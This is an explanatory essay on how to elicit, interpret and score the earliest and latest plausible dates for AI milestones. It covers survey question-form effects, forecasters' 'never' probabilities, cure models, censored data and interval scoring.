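In December 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a correction for people who already know that their ranges are too narrow. He suggests giving a guess and reasonable limits without worrying about percentages, then widening the range by a fixed factor. Just telling people to give wider ranges doesn't help much, because they can't be sure how much they have already allowed for the problem.

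He assumes that such a range contains the truth about 33% of the time. On a bell curve, the range would have to be 1.56 times as wide to contain the truth half the time, and he rounds this to 1.5. For a 95% range, he multiplies the 50% range by three. When a quantity can't be negative, he makes these adjustments on a logarithmic scale, so the limits move by ratios instead of fixed amounts. Block and Harper's results support that choice, because their participants' lower limits were about half their best guesses and their upper limits about double.

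Marta's early and late edges are three and ten years after the end of 2026, and the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale is 5.5 years. Widening the range by a factor of 1.5 on that scale gives limits of 2.2 and 13.5 years, so the window would run from early 2029 to the middle of 2040. Her early edge would stay in 2029, but her late edge would move from 2036 to 2040. Gelman's 95% range would run from 2027 to 2109, which is much less useful to a planner.

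The factor of 1.5 is right only if windows like Marta's contain the milestone about a third of the time, and nobody has measured how often they do. If judging one year at a time already removes most of the overconfidence, the correction would make her window too wide. Gelman tried the method on a footballer's career passing yardage, and his original limits already contained the answer. One example can't settle whether the correction is needed, but it illustrates why the factor should come from the forecaster's own record where one exists.

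### Two forms of the survey question

Surveys of AI researchers include large experiments on how the form of a question affects dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. A random half received fixed-years questions, which asked for the probability of a milestone within a set number of years, usually about 10, 20 and 50. The other half received fixed-probabilities questions, which asked for the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

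Respondents were split at random between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, so the two groups should have given similar dates. The largest milestone was high-level machine intelligence, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-years group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years, while the fixed-probabilities group gave it a 50% chance within 17 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Fixed-years questions also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

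*Forecasting AI Progress* reports the same pattern from 2019. Researchers who were asked fixed-probabilities questions gave 57% shorter waits for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence, so a 40-year wait would become about 17 years. Human-level meant doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In an analysis that included the researchers' backgrounds and the features of the survey, only the form of the question significantly predicted the wait.

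A survey from May 2024 did not show the same pattern. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, such as perceptions and feelings. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the two forms of the question in the year when the curves reached 50%, although the median answers still differed.

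| Group and form of question | Chance by 2034 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, fixed years | 25% | 70% |
| Researchers, fixed probabilities | about 18% | 90% |
| Public, fixed years | 30% | 60% |
| Public, fixed probabilities | about 18% | over 90% |

(The figures of 18% come from drawing a straight line between the median years for 10% and 50%, which were 2030 and 2050 in both groups.)

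People asked about named years gave probabilities closer to 50% for both the near and the distant date, as Tversky and Kahneman's second group did. But the gap in 2100 may have a simpler cause. Dreksler and colleagues point out that people couldn't answer "never" to the fixed-probabilities questions, which may have made their dates earlier.

Anchoring might explain why fixed-years questions usually give later dates. Someone asked for a number of years may start from zero and stop at the first number that seems plausible, which gives an early date. Someone asked for a probability may start from 0% and also stop too soon, which gives a low probability and therefore a late date. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why people in the 2024 survey gave higher probabilities for 2034 when the question named the year.

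Nobody has shown which form is more accurate. Their answers for machine intelligence differ so much that at least one must be far off, but both could be wrong in the same direction.

### All tasks or all occupations

The wording of the milestone can move the date even more than the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about machines doing every task and others about machines doing every occupation. The definitions were otherwise almost the same. Both required that machines be able to do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopted them.

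| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart. One difference is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. Another is that before the question about all occupations, researchers estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate when that would happen.

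The second difference could matter a lot in an interview, because someone who has just spent a minute picturing the hardest job to automate will probably find a long delay less surprising. If Marta's interviewer wants to ask which kitchen robots would take longest to be able to work in, they should first write down her earliest and latest dates.

The 2023 survey also took a third approach, asking researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area had come since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from that rate of progress and got a median wait of 19 years, compared with 24 for all tasks and 93 for all occupations. The estimate for occupations is much later than the other two, though that doesn't make it wrong.

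### Which way a surprise question should lean

The surprise interview mixes the two survey forms, but when Marta answers, she is considering whether the robot will exist by a named year. Her dates should therefore shift in the same direction as answers to fixed-years questions.

That tends to move the latest date later. Suppose her threshold for surprise is 20%, and she would give the robot cook an 85% chance by 2045 if she worked from fixed probabilities, but only 70% if someone named the year. In the first case, the robot's absence in 2045 would surprise her, because she gave it only a 15% chance. In the second, she gave it 30%, so it wouldn't surprise her and the interviewer would have to ask about later years.

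The evidence conflicts on whether naming the year moves the early edge later or earlier. The surveys on machine intelligence suggest that it moves the whole curve later, which would move the early edge later too. In the survey on subjective experience, it drew probabilities towards 50%, which would make early arrival seem less surprising and move the early edge earlier.

Starting the search at next year may make the late edge earlier again. But the anchoring that Epley and Gilovich describe can only move an edge among the years Marta already finds plausible for it, while the form of the question doubled the wait in 2023. So her late edge will probably be later than the matching date from a fixed-probabilities question. This inference is drawn from people who had to produce numbers, which Marta doesn't have to do, so an analyst shouldn't subtract anything from her dates to correct for the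 difference.

### Rules for the interviewer

Interviewers can't yet prevent these effects, but they can measure them. For each edge, the interviewer can toss a coin to decide whether to start with next year and move later or start with the outer year and move earlier. Across a group of forecasters, the average difference between answers in the two directions estimates the effect of the order. If late edges have a standard deviation of ten years, an interviewer would need about 63 people for each direction to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-year effect. If each person answers in both directions, and the difference between their two answers has a standard deviation of five years, about ten people would be enough.

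The outer year should be the same for everyone and well beyond any likely late edge. When the search moves later, the interviewer should not reveal where the list ends.

The interviewer should finish with one edge before starting on the other, and toss another coin to decide which comes first. Otherwise the early edge may become the anchor for the late one, just as people's second answers about the journey time to Heathrow depended on their first. Spending a few minutes on another subject between the two would help. Before the arrival questions, the interviewer could also ask why the robot might come early, and before the delay questions, why it might take long. That should make Marta search her knowledge twice, but having an explanation may also make an outcome less surprising. Every forecaster should therefore get the same prompts, including in any practice cases that measure their thresholds.

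The interviewer should then repeat the interview in the opposite direction after a few weeks, which should be long enough for Marta to forget most of her answers. If her late edge was 2036 on the way up and is 2041 on the way down, the interviewer should record both years rather than a date halfway between them, because the five-year gap shows how unsure she is of the edge itself.

Before comparing the two sessions, the interviewer has to check what has happened between them. If another company has demonstrated a gripper that can hold a wet onion, Marta may have good reason to change her dates, and the difference no longer measures the effect of the order. It helps to include in both sessions a second milestone from a field that is changing more slowly. If her edges for that milestone also move by five years, the gripper probably doesn't explain the change in the first.

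## When the milestone may never occur

Marta could name a late edge because she expects a robot cook sooner or later. Ines could too, since a 7% chance every year eventually adds up to near certainty. Other forecasters aren't so sure that a milestone will ever occur. *Quick Polls on AI Timelines*, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked for the median year in which AI would be able to do the intellectual work of human experts. One commenter gave AGI a chance of much less than 1 in 10,000 by the end of 2035, but had no idea how to find a median. They tried a random number generator, which gave 2158 and then 2083, and they couldn't say which was better. AGI seemed inevitable to them if science kept advancing, but they allowed that it might be unattainable.

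This person would answer "surprised" to the arrival question for every year up to 2035. They might answer "not surprised" to the delay question no matter how late a year the interviewer named.

### Why only the late edge disappears

Suppose Ines moves 20 of her hundred counters into the box marked "never" and keeps the other 80 in the same proportions as before. Her never share, written q, is now 20%. The two probabilities behind her answers become:

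- has happened by the end of year t: (1 − q) × (1 − 0.93^t)
- has still not happened: q + (1 − q) × 0.93^t

In the second line, 0.93^t shrinks towards zero as the years pass, but q stays the same. The chance of no arrival never falls below 20%, so no delay can surprise her if her threshold is 10%. A late edge exists only if q is below θ.

| Never share | Early edge | Late edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | year 2 | year 32 |
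| 5% | year 2 | year 41 |
| 9% | year 2 | year 63 |
| 20% | year 2 | none |
| 60% | year 4 | none |

The early edge hardly moves, because the "never" share only scales down the chance of arrival. A 20% share lowers the chance of arrival by the end of year 2 from 13.5% to 10.8%, which is still above the threshold. The early edge would disappear only if Ines put more than 90 counters on "never".

The late edge is much more sensitive to the never share. With a never share of 9%, only one percentage point is left for ordinary delay before the total reaches 10%, so Ines has to wait until she has used nearly all her other counters. Raising the never share from 8% to 9% moves the late edge from year 53 to year 63, and few people know their never share to the nearest percentage point. A very distant late edge may therefore mean that the forecaster expects slow progress, or only that their never share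 is just below their threshold.

Shackle's scale gives the same result. Olga graded her surprise at the wardrobe prize "never" being won at 0.4, so her surprise at "still not won" could not rise above 0.4 in any year. On either account of surprise, a forecaster who wouldn't be surprised by "never" has no late edge.

### Four things "never" can mean

Some people put counters on "never" because they think the milestone may be impossible. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, estimated when AGI would arrive from little more than how long people had been trying and how much effort they had put in. He gave an initial weight of 10% to AGI being impossible in his central estimate, and 20% in his most cautious one. The years of failure since then can only have raised that weight, so a forecaster who shared his central view and had a threshold of 10% would have no late edge.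 Their early edge would be about 2044, the year in which the model reaches 10% according to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022). Epoch AI can place the 50% and 90% dates only "after 2100". (Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI systems already were, so the pattern matters more here than the dates.)

A possible milestone may also never occur because a government bans the work or a catastrophe ends it. Many surveys tell people to ignore such events. A 2011 poll by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". That wording excludes catastrophes but not necessarily bans.

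Such an instruction can restore a late edge. Suppose 5 of Ines's 20 "never" counters stand for impossibility and 15 for a ban. If the interviewer tells her to assume there will be no ban, she removes those 15, which leaves 5 "never" counters out of 85, or about 6%. Her late edge is then year 44. Anyone who quotes "year 44" without the assumption will make her sound much more confident than she is.

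People also say "never" when they mean "later than I can imagine". The forum poll separated the two by offering years up to 2300, then "later", then "never". If an interview asks only about dates up to 2100, someone who expects the milestone in 2400 and someone who thinks it impossible will give identical answers to the delay question. Strictly, only the second person has a never share, though the difference may not matter to a planner with a thirty-year budget.

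The last possibility is that a test is discontinued while programs are still improving at the ability it measures. The Winograd Schema Challenge was a contest in which programs had to work out what a pronoun referred to in sentences that take common sense to understand. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, an essay from a contest on the forecasting site, reports that users were following progress in the challenge when the organisers cancelled it. The users then expected significant progress in the following year's contest, but the organisers cancelled that one too, apparently for good. Meanwhile, programs did much better on a Winograd test within GLUE, a set of language benchmarks. A forecaster who had predicted a win in the contest itself would have been waiting for something that could no longer happen.

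Researchers can also lose interest in a test that nobody has cancelled. Another question on the site required an AI to master the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames of play. The best system at the time of the essay needed 1.2 billion. If researchers had then moved on to other games, AI might never have met the limit, however capable it became.

Current milestones carry the same risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. That forecast depends on METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo worried that METR would more or less have given up measuring by 2027, because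 the tests get exponentially more expensive as the tasks get longer. If that happens, a model could pass the eight-hour mark without anyone recording it.

The interviewer can plan for a cancelled test when writing down the milestone. The judges of the robot cook could be allowed to accept an equivalent test if the original one ends. If there is no substitute, the interviewer should specify whether a cancelled test counts as "did not happen" or makes the forecast void. Otherwise, Ines doesn't know whether to set aside any "never" counters for a cancellation.

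### What the interviewer can do

The simplest remedy is for the interviewer to ask, before the delay questions, "Would you be surprised if this never happened?" If Ines says no, she has no late edge, and the interviewer can skip a search that would otherwise run to the outer year. If she says yes, she has a late edge, but it may be too distant to be useful.

Asking whether "never" would surprise a forecaster also checks her answers for consistency. If it wouldn't, she can't consistently say she'd be surprised if the milestone hadn't happened by 2050. A forecaster who gives both answers may be thinking, "Either it comes by 2050 or it can't be done", and leaving out the second possibility when she answers the question about delay. The extra question doesn't show whether she puts the chance of "never" at 20% or 60%, since she would answer "not surprised" in both cases.

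Another remedy is to ask for a *conditional window*. The interviewer says, "Suppose you learned that this will happen at some date, but not when", and then asks the arrival and delay questions as usual. Ines sets aside her 20 "never" counters and answers from the remaining 80, which gives her original window of year 2 to year 32. The interviewer records this window together with her never share of 20%.

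To recombine the two, let G(t) be the chance of arrival by the end of year t, supposing that the milestone arrives at all. Then

F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

The conditional window contains more than 1 − 2θ of the probability in G, so the overall chance that the milestone arrives inside it is more than (1 − q) × (1 − 2θ). With a threshold θ of 10% and a never share q of 20%, that chance is more than 64%. For Ines, the probabilities are 67% inside the window, 6% before it, 8% after it and 20% never, which add up to 101% because of rounding.

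The interviewer still has to find q, and can't use a bet to do it because nobody can collect winnings on "never". The interviewer can use the bag of a hundred counters suggested for checking Marta's window, but should ask Ines whether "never" or drawing a winning counter is more likely, rather than which bet she prefers. If she can't choose when 20 of the counters are winners, her never share is about 20%.

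A conditional window is easy to misquote. "Between year 2 and year 32" sounds like a complete forecast, and a reader who drops the never share will be too confident that the milestone will arrive. Ines's median is year 10 if she assumes the milestone arrives, but year 14 if she includes the never share. If her never share were 50% or more, she would have no overall median.

The interviewer can instead stop at a fixed year and record that there was no late edge up to then. Rodney Brooks uses a personal cut-off, "not in my lifetime". A cut-off makes the forecast easy to check, but a milestone that hasn't occurred by then may still occur later. In 2016, Metaculus users forecast whether an AI would beat people at poker with three or more players. According to Metaculus, the question closed with the answer "no" two years before an AI did it. The users' forecast had been near the middle of the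 range, so neither outcome would have surprised them much.

Some surveys combine a cut-off with a condition, as in "Supposing it happens within fifty years, when?" The cut-off then affects the answer. Ines's late edge is year 32 when she supposes arrival at any date, year 29 when she supposes arrival within fifty years, and year 17 when she supposes arrival within twenty. Her beliefs are the same each time, but an earlier cut-off excludes more of the late years.

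Finally, the interviewer can leave the late edge open by writing "from year 2, no late edge". This matches what Ines said, and it may be enough for a regulator who mainly fears early arrival. But it doesn't record how likely she thinks "never" is, and a forecaster who wants to avoid being proved wrong can leave every late edge open. A window without a late edge also needs its own scoring rule.

The following table applies the remedies to three forecasters who agree about everything except the never share.

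| Never share | Would "never" surprise them? | Window, supposing it arrives | Search stopped at year 50 | Late edge left open if there is none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | yes | years 2 to 32 | from year 2, no late edge found | years 2 to 63 |
| 20% | no | years 2 to 32 | from year 2, no late edge found | from year 2 |
| 60% | no | years 2 to 32 | from year 4, no late edge found | from year 4 |

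The conditional windows are identical, so they are of little use without the never share. Combined with the never share, they are the only records that show how all three forecasters differ. It is probably best to ask the ordinary arrival questions first, then ask about "never", and, if "never" would not be surprising, ask for q and a conditional window. The ordinary early edge is worth keeping because supposing that the milestone arrives can make the early edge too early. For example, the forecaster with a never share of 60% says year 2 under that supposition but year 4 without it.

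### Cure models

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic for patients who may or may not relapse after treatment. A *mixture cure model* divides the patients into two groups. A fraction q are cured and will never relapse, while the others relapse sooner or later. If S(t) is the share of the second group who are still well after t years, then the share of all patients who are still well is

q + (1 − q) × S(t)

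This is Ines's formula for "still not happened", with S(t) in place of 0.93^t. In an ordinary survival model, everybody eventually relapses, so the curve falls to zero, whereas a cure model's curve levels off at q.

With hundreds of patients and a long study, a statistician can see the curve level off and estimate the cured fraction from its height. In a short study, the data may fit either a large cured fraction or a small one with many slow relapses. An AI milestone provides even less information than a short study because it is like a single patient, whose history has no level stretch from which to estimate q. The cure model shows how the probability that the milestone never occurs fits together with a set of dates, but the forecaster still has to supply both.

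Statisticians also distinguish patients who were cured from those who never relapse because something else happened first. If a patient dies of a heart attack before relapsing, the heart attack is a *competing event*, and the treatment may not have cured them. A ban on the research or the cancellation of a test is also a competing event, whereas a milestone that was impossible all along is like a cured patient. The difference affects what a forecaster should conclude from a long wait.

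### How the never share grows during the wait

Ines starts with 20 counters on "never" and 80 on the coming years. If ten years pass without the milestone, 41 of those 80 have been used up and 39 remain. She still has all 20 "never" counters, which now make up 20 of the 59 left, or 34%. The general rule after n years without arrival is

new q = q ÷ (q + (1 − q) × 0.93^n)

If the milestone still hasn't occurred, her probability that it never will rises to 52% after twenty years and 69% after thirty. This increase lowers the chance of arrival in the next year from 5.6% at the start to 4.6% after ten years.

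This can remove a late edge that she had at the start. With a never share of 5%, she has a late edge of year 41 in her first interview. After eleven years without the milestone, her never share has passed 10%, and she has no late edge in a new interview. Her answers are consistent, because in the first interview she judged the whole wait from the beginning, and in the new one she knows that the milestone didn't occur in the first eleven years. An interviewer who repeats the questions should therefore expect some people to lose their late edge as time passes, and should not take this as a sign of carelessness.

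The sooner a forecaster expected success, the faster the never share should rise. Davidson counts each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a trial that might have produced AGI. His central estimate for the first year is 1 chance in 300. With a starting chance that low, 64 years of failure are not very surprising. In the version of his model that counts only calendar years, they would raise a 10% weight on "impossible" to just 12%. Someone who started in 1956 with the same 10% but expected a 7% chance each year would have reached 92% by the end of 2020.

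Failure can also lower a forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance. Ines is sure the chance is 7% if the milestone is possible, but most forecasters would start to doubt such a figure after a long wait. In Epoch AI's examples, a forecaster starts at 1 in 100 and sees a hundred failures. They should then say 1 in 200 if they held the starting figure loosely, or 1 in 110 if they held it firmly. A forecaster who lowers the yearly chance has less reason to raise the never share, since slow progress can explain part of the wait.

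All this assumes that the "never" counters stand for impossibility. Suppose they stand for a competing event instead. Each year there is a 7% chance that a robot passes the test and a 1.75% chance that the sponsors cancel it first. Passing is four times as likely as cancellation, so the never share is again 20%. If neither has happened after ten years, the yearly chances haven't changed and the never share is still 20%. It jumps to 100% if the sponsors cancel. An interviewer therefore needs to know which kind of "never" the forecaster has in mind to say what the never share should be ten years later.

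The rule also assumes that Ines has learned nothing during the wait except that the milestone hasn't arrived. If robots now succeed in six kitchens out of ten, where they once failed in all of them, she has good reason to lower her never share even though ten years have passed without the milestone.

### "Never" in surveys of AI experts

At the AI@50 conference in 2006, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that, of 123 people, 50 answered "never", 50 answered "more than 50 years", and 23 gave an earlier date. On the same day, 21% said that we would never understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% said the same about the brain's architecture.

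These are percentages of people, so the 41% who said "never" to the first question don't imply a 41% probability that the milestone will never occur. Someone who was certain that machines would never manage it might tick "never", but so might someone who thought that 60% likely. The size of the gap between the answers to the questions suggests that people chose "never" partly in reaction to the phrase "every other aspect of human intelligence".

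In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked fixed-probabilities questions: by what year would the chance of such machines existing reach 10%, 50% and 90%, assuming no major disruption to science? People could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

| Probability to be reached | People who ticked "never" | What the tick implies |
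|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | never share above 90% |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | never share above 50% |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | never share above 10% |

(The right-hand column assumes that people used the box consistently and did not just mean "after 5000".)

The bottom row roughly measures how often the surprise interview would fail to produce a late edge. With a threshold of 10%, about one in six of these people would have had none, even after being told to ignore disruptions.

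Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their median date for a 90% probability, 2075, describes only the people who named a year. If we add the 28 people who answered "never" and treat their answers as later than any named year, the median moves to about the 60th percentile of the named years. That year must be 2075 or later, and is probably well after 2075.

The survey also suggests that people do not always mean "never" literally. An earlier question listed research approaches that might contribute to such machines, and 17.8% of the respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two people said that the probability would never reach 10%, so most of the 30 must have named a year by which it would be at least 10%. Perhaps they ticked the box to express general doubt. An interviewer who gets a quick "never" should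 ask what the forecaster means by it before counting it as a probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in two stages in its survey of April and May 2026. It first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its own panel would agree that AGI existed. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

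The median expert gave 80% for the first part. For the second, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

| By the end of | Experts, supposing AGI before 2100 | Experts, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
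| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The right-hand column is the middle column multiplied by 80%. This is approximate, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The Institute's heading refers to "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition, which appears in the text below. Readers will take the heading to mean that experts consider AGI by 2050 as likely as not, when the two answers together imply about a 40% chance.

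A 20% threshold would give these experts a window from 2039 to the end of 2099, while a 10% threshold would give them no latest date this century. The remaining 20% probability includes the chance that the milestone never occurs, but also the chances that it occurs after 2100, that the panel no longer exists to vote, or that the panel can't agree.

The latest date can be very far off even when the forecaster expects the milestone to arrive, as forecasts of superintelligence show. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. Second-hand accounts put Kokotajlo's 10th to 90th percentile range at 2027 to 2195, and his colleague Eli Lifland's at 2028 to 2165. A search of the project's own posts did not turn up these figures, so they need to be confirmed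 before anyone relies on them.

If they are right, both men would have a late edge at a threshold of 10%, but it would be so distant that a planner might as well treat it as open. They do not seem to put a large probability on superintelligence never being built. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), they write that it "will eventually be built" and stress that they are highly uncertain when. For AGI, Kokotajlo's late edge comes much sooner. In December 2025 he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, so at a threshold of 10% its absence by that year would surprise him.

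The late end of a forecast can move a long way even without a large probability that the milestone never occurs. For example, Lifland adjusted the project's model, apparently for the full automation of coding, because he thought it might contain unknown mistakes and that a shortage of data might slow progress. He moved the median from late 2030 to the middle of 2032, and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

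## How to test whether the windows are calibrated

Marta's window for the robot cook can't show by itself whether her windows are calibrated. An analyst needs many of her windows and a standard for how often milestones should fall outside them.

### Early misses and late misses

A milestone that arrives before its early edge is an *early miss*. One that hasn't arrived by the end of its late edge is a *late miss*, even if it never arrives. With a threshold of 10%, calibrated windows have an early miss for at most about one milestone in ten and a late miss for at most about one in ten. The *coverage*, which is the share of milestones that arrive inside their windows, should therefore be at least 80%.

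A forecaster could pass this test by answering "next year to 2300" every time. The definition of the early edge allows a stricter test, in which fewer than 10% of milestones should arrive before the early-edge year starts and at least 10% should have arrived by the time it ends. Someone who always names next year fails this test unless at least 10% of the milestones arrive in that year.

Early and late misses need to be counted separately. Suppose a forecaster gives a hundred windows and twenty miss, for a coverage of exactly 80%. If ten misses are early and ten are late, nothing is wrong. If nineteen are early and one is late, the forecaster consistently expects progress to be slower than it is, and a regulator who relied on the early edges would have been caught unprepared almost twice as often as the windows implied.

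### Why the first results look bad

Building a track record by comparing each milestone with its window when it arrives makes good forecasters look bad. Suppose Ines gives the same window, year 2 to year 32, for a thousand unrelated milestones, and she is exactly right that each has a 7% chance of arriving in any year.

| Years since the interview | Milestones that have arrived | Arrived before the early edge | Early misses as a share of arrivals |
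|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 2 | 135 | 70 | 52% |
| 5 | 304 | 70 | 23% |
| 10 | 516 | 70 | 14% |
| 32 | 902 | 70 | 8% |

After five years, about 30% of the milestones have arrived, and 23% of those came before the early edge. Ines seems to have more than twice as many early misses as she should, although her forecasts are perfect and the true rate is 7%. This happens because the count already includes all the early misses but leaves out most of the milestones that will take longer.

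Lehmann (2025) simulated 100,000 events to study this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. The simulated forecaster knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Even so, events seemed to happen more often than forecast until every deadline had passed.

Earthquake forecasts provide a real example. In 2008 the U.S. Geological Survey published 30-year forecasts for California. It gave the area around Ridgecrest less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7, and one of magnitude 7.1 struck there in 2019. That earthquake alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a fair count has to include all the areas where no such earthquake has happened, and the forecasts run until 2038.

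Lehmann also looked at 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. Only 35 of them had deadlines still to come, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, compared with the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That is a large shift from 1.7% of the questions. (Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record.)

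A set of AI milestones will usually contain a much larger share of unresolved questions. Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions about AI dates in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. Only seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecasters expected. He recognised that early arrivals would dominate such a short list, so he also checked how many of the 41 forecasters had expected to resolve by then.

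The bias can also make a forecaster look better calibrated than they are. Someone who gives near dates too much probability will have fewer early misses than their windows allow, but the bias inflates the count and may bring it close to the expected number.

### Scoring every edge when it comes due

The remedy is to score each early edge once its year has passed, whether or not the milestone has arrived. All of Ines's thousand early edges can be scored at the end of year 2. The analyst then finds 70 early misses out of 1,000, which is the true rate of 7%.

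The analyst should also wait to score the late edges. A milestone that arrives in year 10 is already known not to be a late miss, but no late miss can be recorded before year 32. If the analyst recorded successes as milestones arrived, Ines's late edges would look flawless until then. The analyst should therefore count all thousand milestones at the end of year 32, when about 98 will still not have arrived.

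Anyone who tests the interview on past milestones to get quick results needs a similar rule. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping a question only if every possible answer could be checked by now. It gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster in 2025 who knows that the question has been settled can infer that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set used to test language models and at least 10% in another.

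Waiting can also bias the record, because the late edges of short windows pass first. If a forecaster does well on milestones two years away and badly on those twenty years away, the record will look too good for a long time. Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for each year, so that an analyst can score the forecast up to any date. Tomas's hundred counters would allow this, but Marta's two edges can only be scored at two dates.

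### Using the milestones that are still waiting

Statisticians call a case *censored* when they know the event hadn't happened by some date but don't know what happened afterwards. *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* gives three common causes: researchers lose contact with a patient, something else intervenes, or too little time has passed. An AI milestone can be censored in the same ways, for example if nobody runs the test any more, a government bans the work, or the late edge is still years off.

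A censored milestone still carries some information. If it hasn't arrived three years after the interview, it clearly didn't arrive in any of those three years. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate* uses this by working out, year by year, what share of the milestones still being followed got through the year without arriving, and then multiplying the shares together. In symbols, if n milestones are still waiting at the start of a year and d of them arrive during it, then

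share still waiting at the end = share still waiting at the start × (1 − d ÷ n)

Suppose a forecaster gave twenty milestones the same late edge, five years after the interview. Ten of the interviews took place five years ago and ten took place three years ago. Eight milestones arrived within three years of the interview, five from the older group and three from the newer one. The other seven in the newer group are censored at three years, so only the remaining five in the older group enter year 4.

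| Year after the interview | Waiting at the start | Arrived in the year | Got through the year | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 18 | 3 | 83% | 75% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% | 24% |

An estimated 24% of such milestones are late misses, compared with the 10% that the forecaster's threshold allows. Dropping the seven censored milestones would have given 2 out of 13, or 15%. That is too low, because it keeps the newer group's three arrivals but leaves out its slower milestones. Counting only the older ten gives 20%, which is a fair figure but ignores half the data.

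Because windows usually differ in length, the analyst can measure each wait as a fraction of the time from the interview to the late edge, which puts every late edge at 1. Long windows drop out of the calculation early on this scale, so the estimate is sound only if the forecaster is about equally good at long and short windows.

The method also assumes that censored milestones are like those still being followed. *Survival Analysis Part I* explains that multiplying the yearly shares together relies on events occurring independently. With AI, the newer interviews may come from a period of faster progress. People may also stop running a test because it looks hopeless, which removes the milestones most likely to be late.

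### The interval score

Coverage says nothing about how useful the windows are. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% by giving eight windows that are centuries wide and two that are bound to fail. The *interval score* deals with this by charging for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths. In the terms used here, with E for the early edge, L for the late edge and y for the year of arrival, it is

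score = (L − E) + (1 ÷ θ) × (years by which y falls before E) + (1 ÷ θ) × (years by which y falls after L)

Lower scores are better. At most one of the last two terms applies to any milestone, and neither does if the milestone arrives inside the window. With a threshold of 10%, the window has 80% confidence and each year of a miss adds ten points. A window of 2028 to 2040 scores 12, its width, if the milestone arrives in 2030. If it arrives in 2026, two years before the early edge, the score is 12 + 20 = 32.

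| Window | Arrives in 2026 | Arrives in 2030 | Arrives in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2040 | 32 | 12 | 12 |
| 2029 to 2032 | 33 | 3 | 43 |
| 2026 to 2060 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

The narrow window in the middle row has the best score by far if the milestone arrives in 2030, but scores very badly if it arrives in 2036. The very wide window never misses in this table but has the worst score in two of the three columns.

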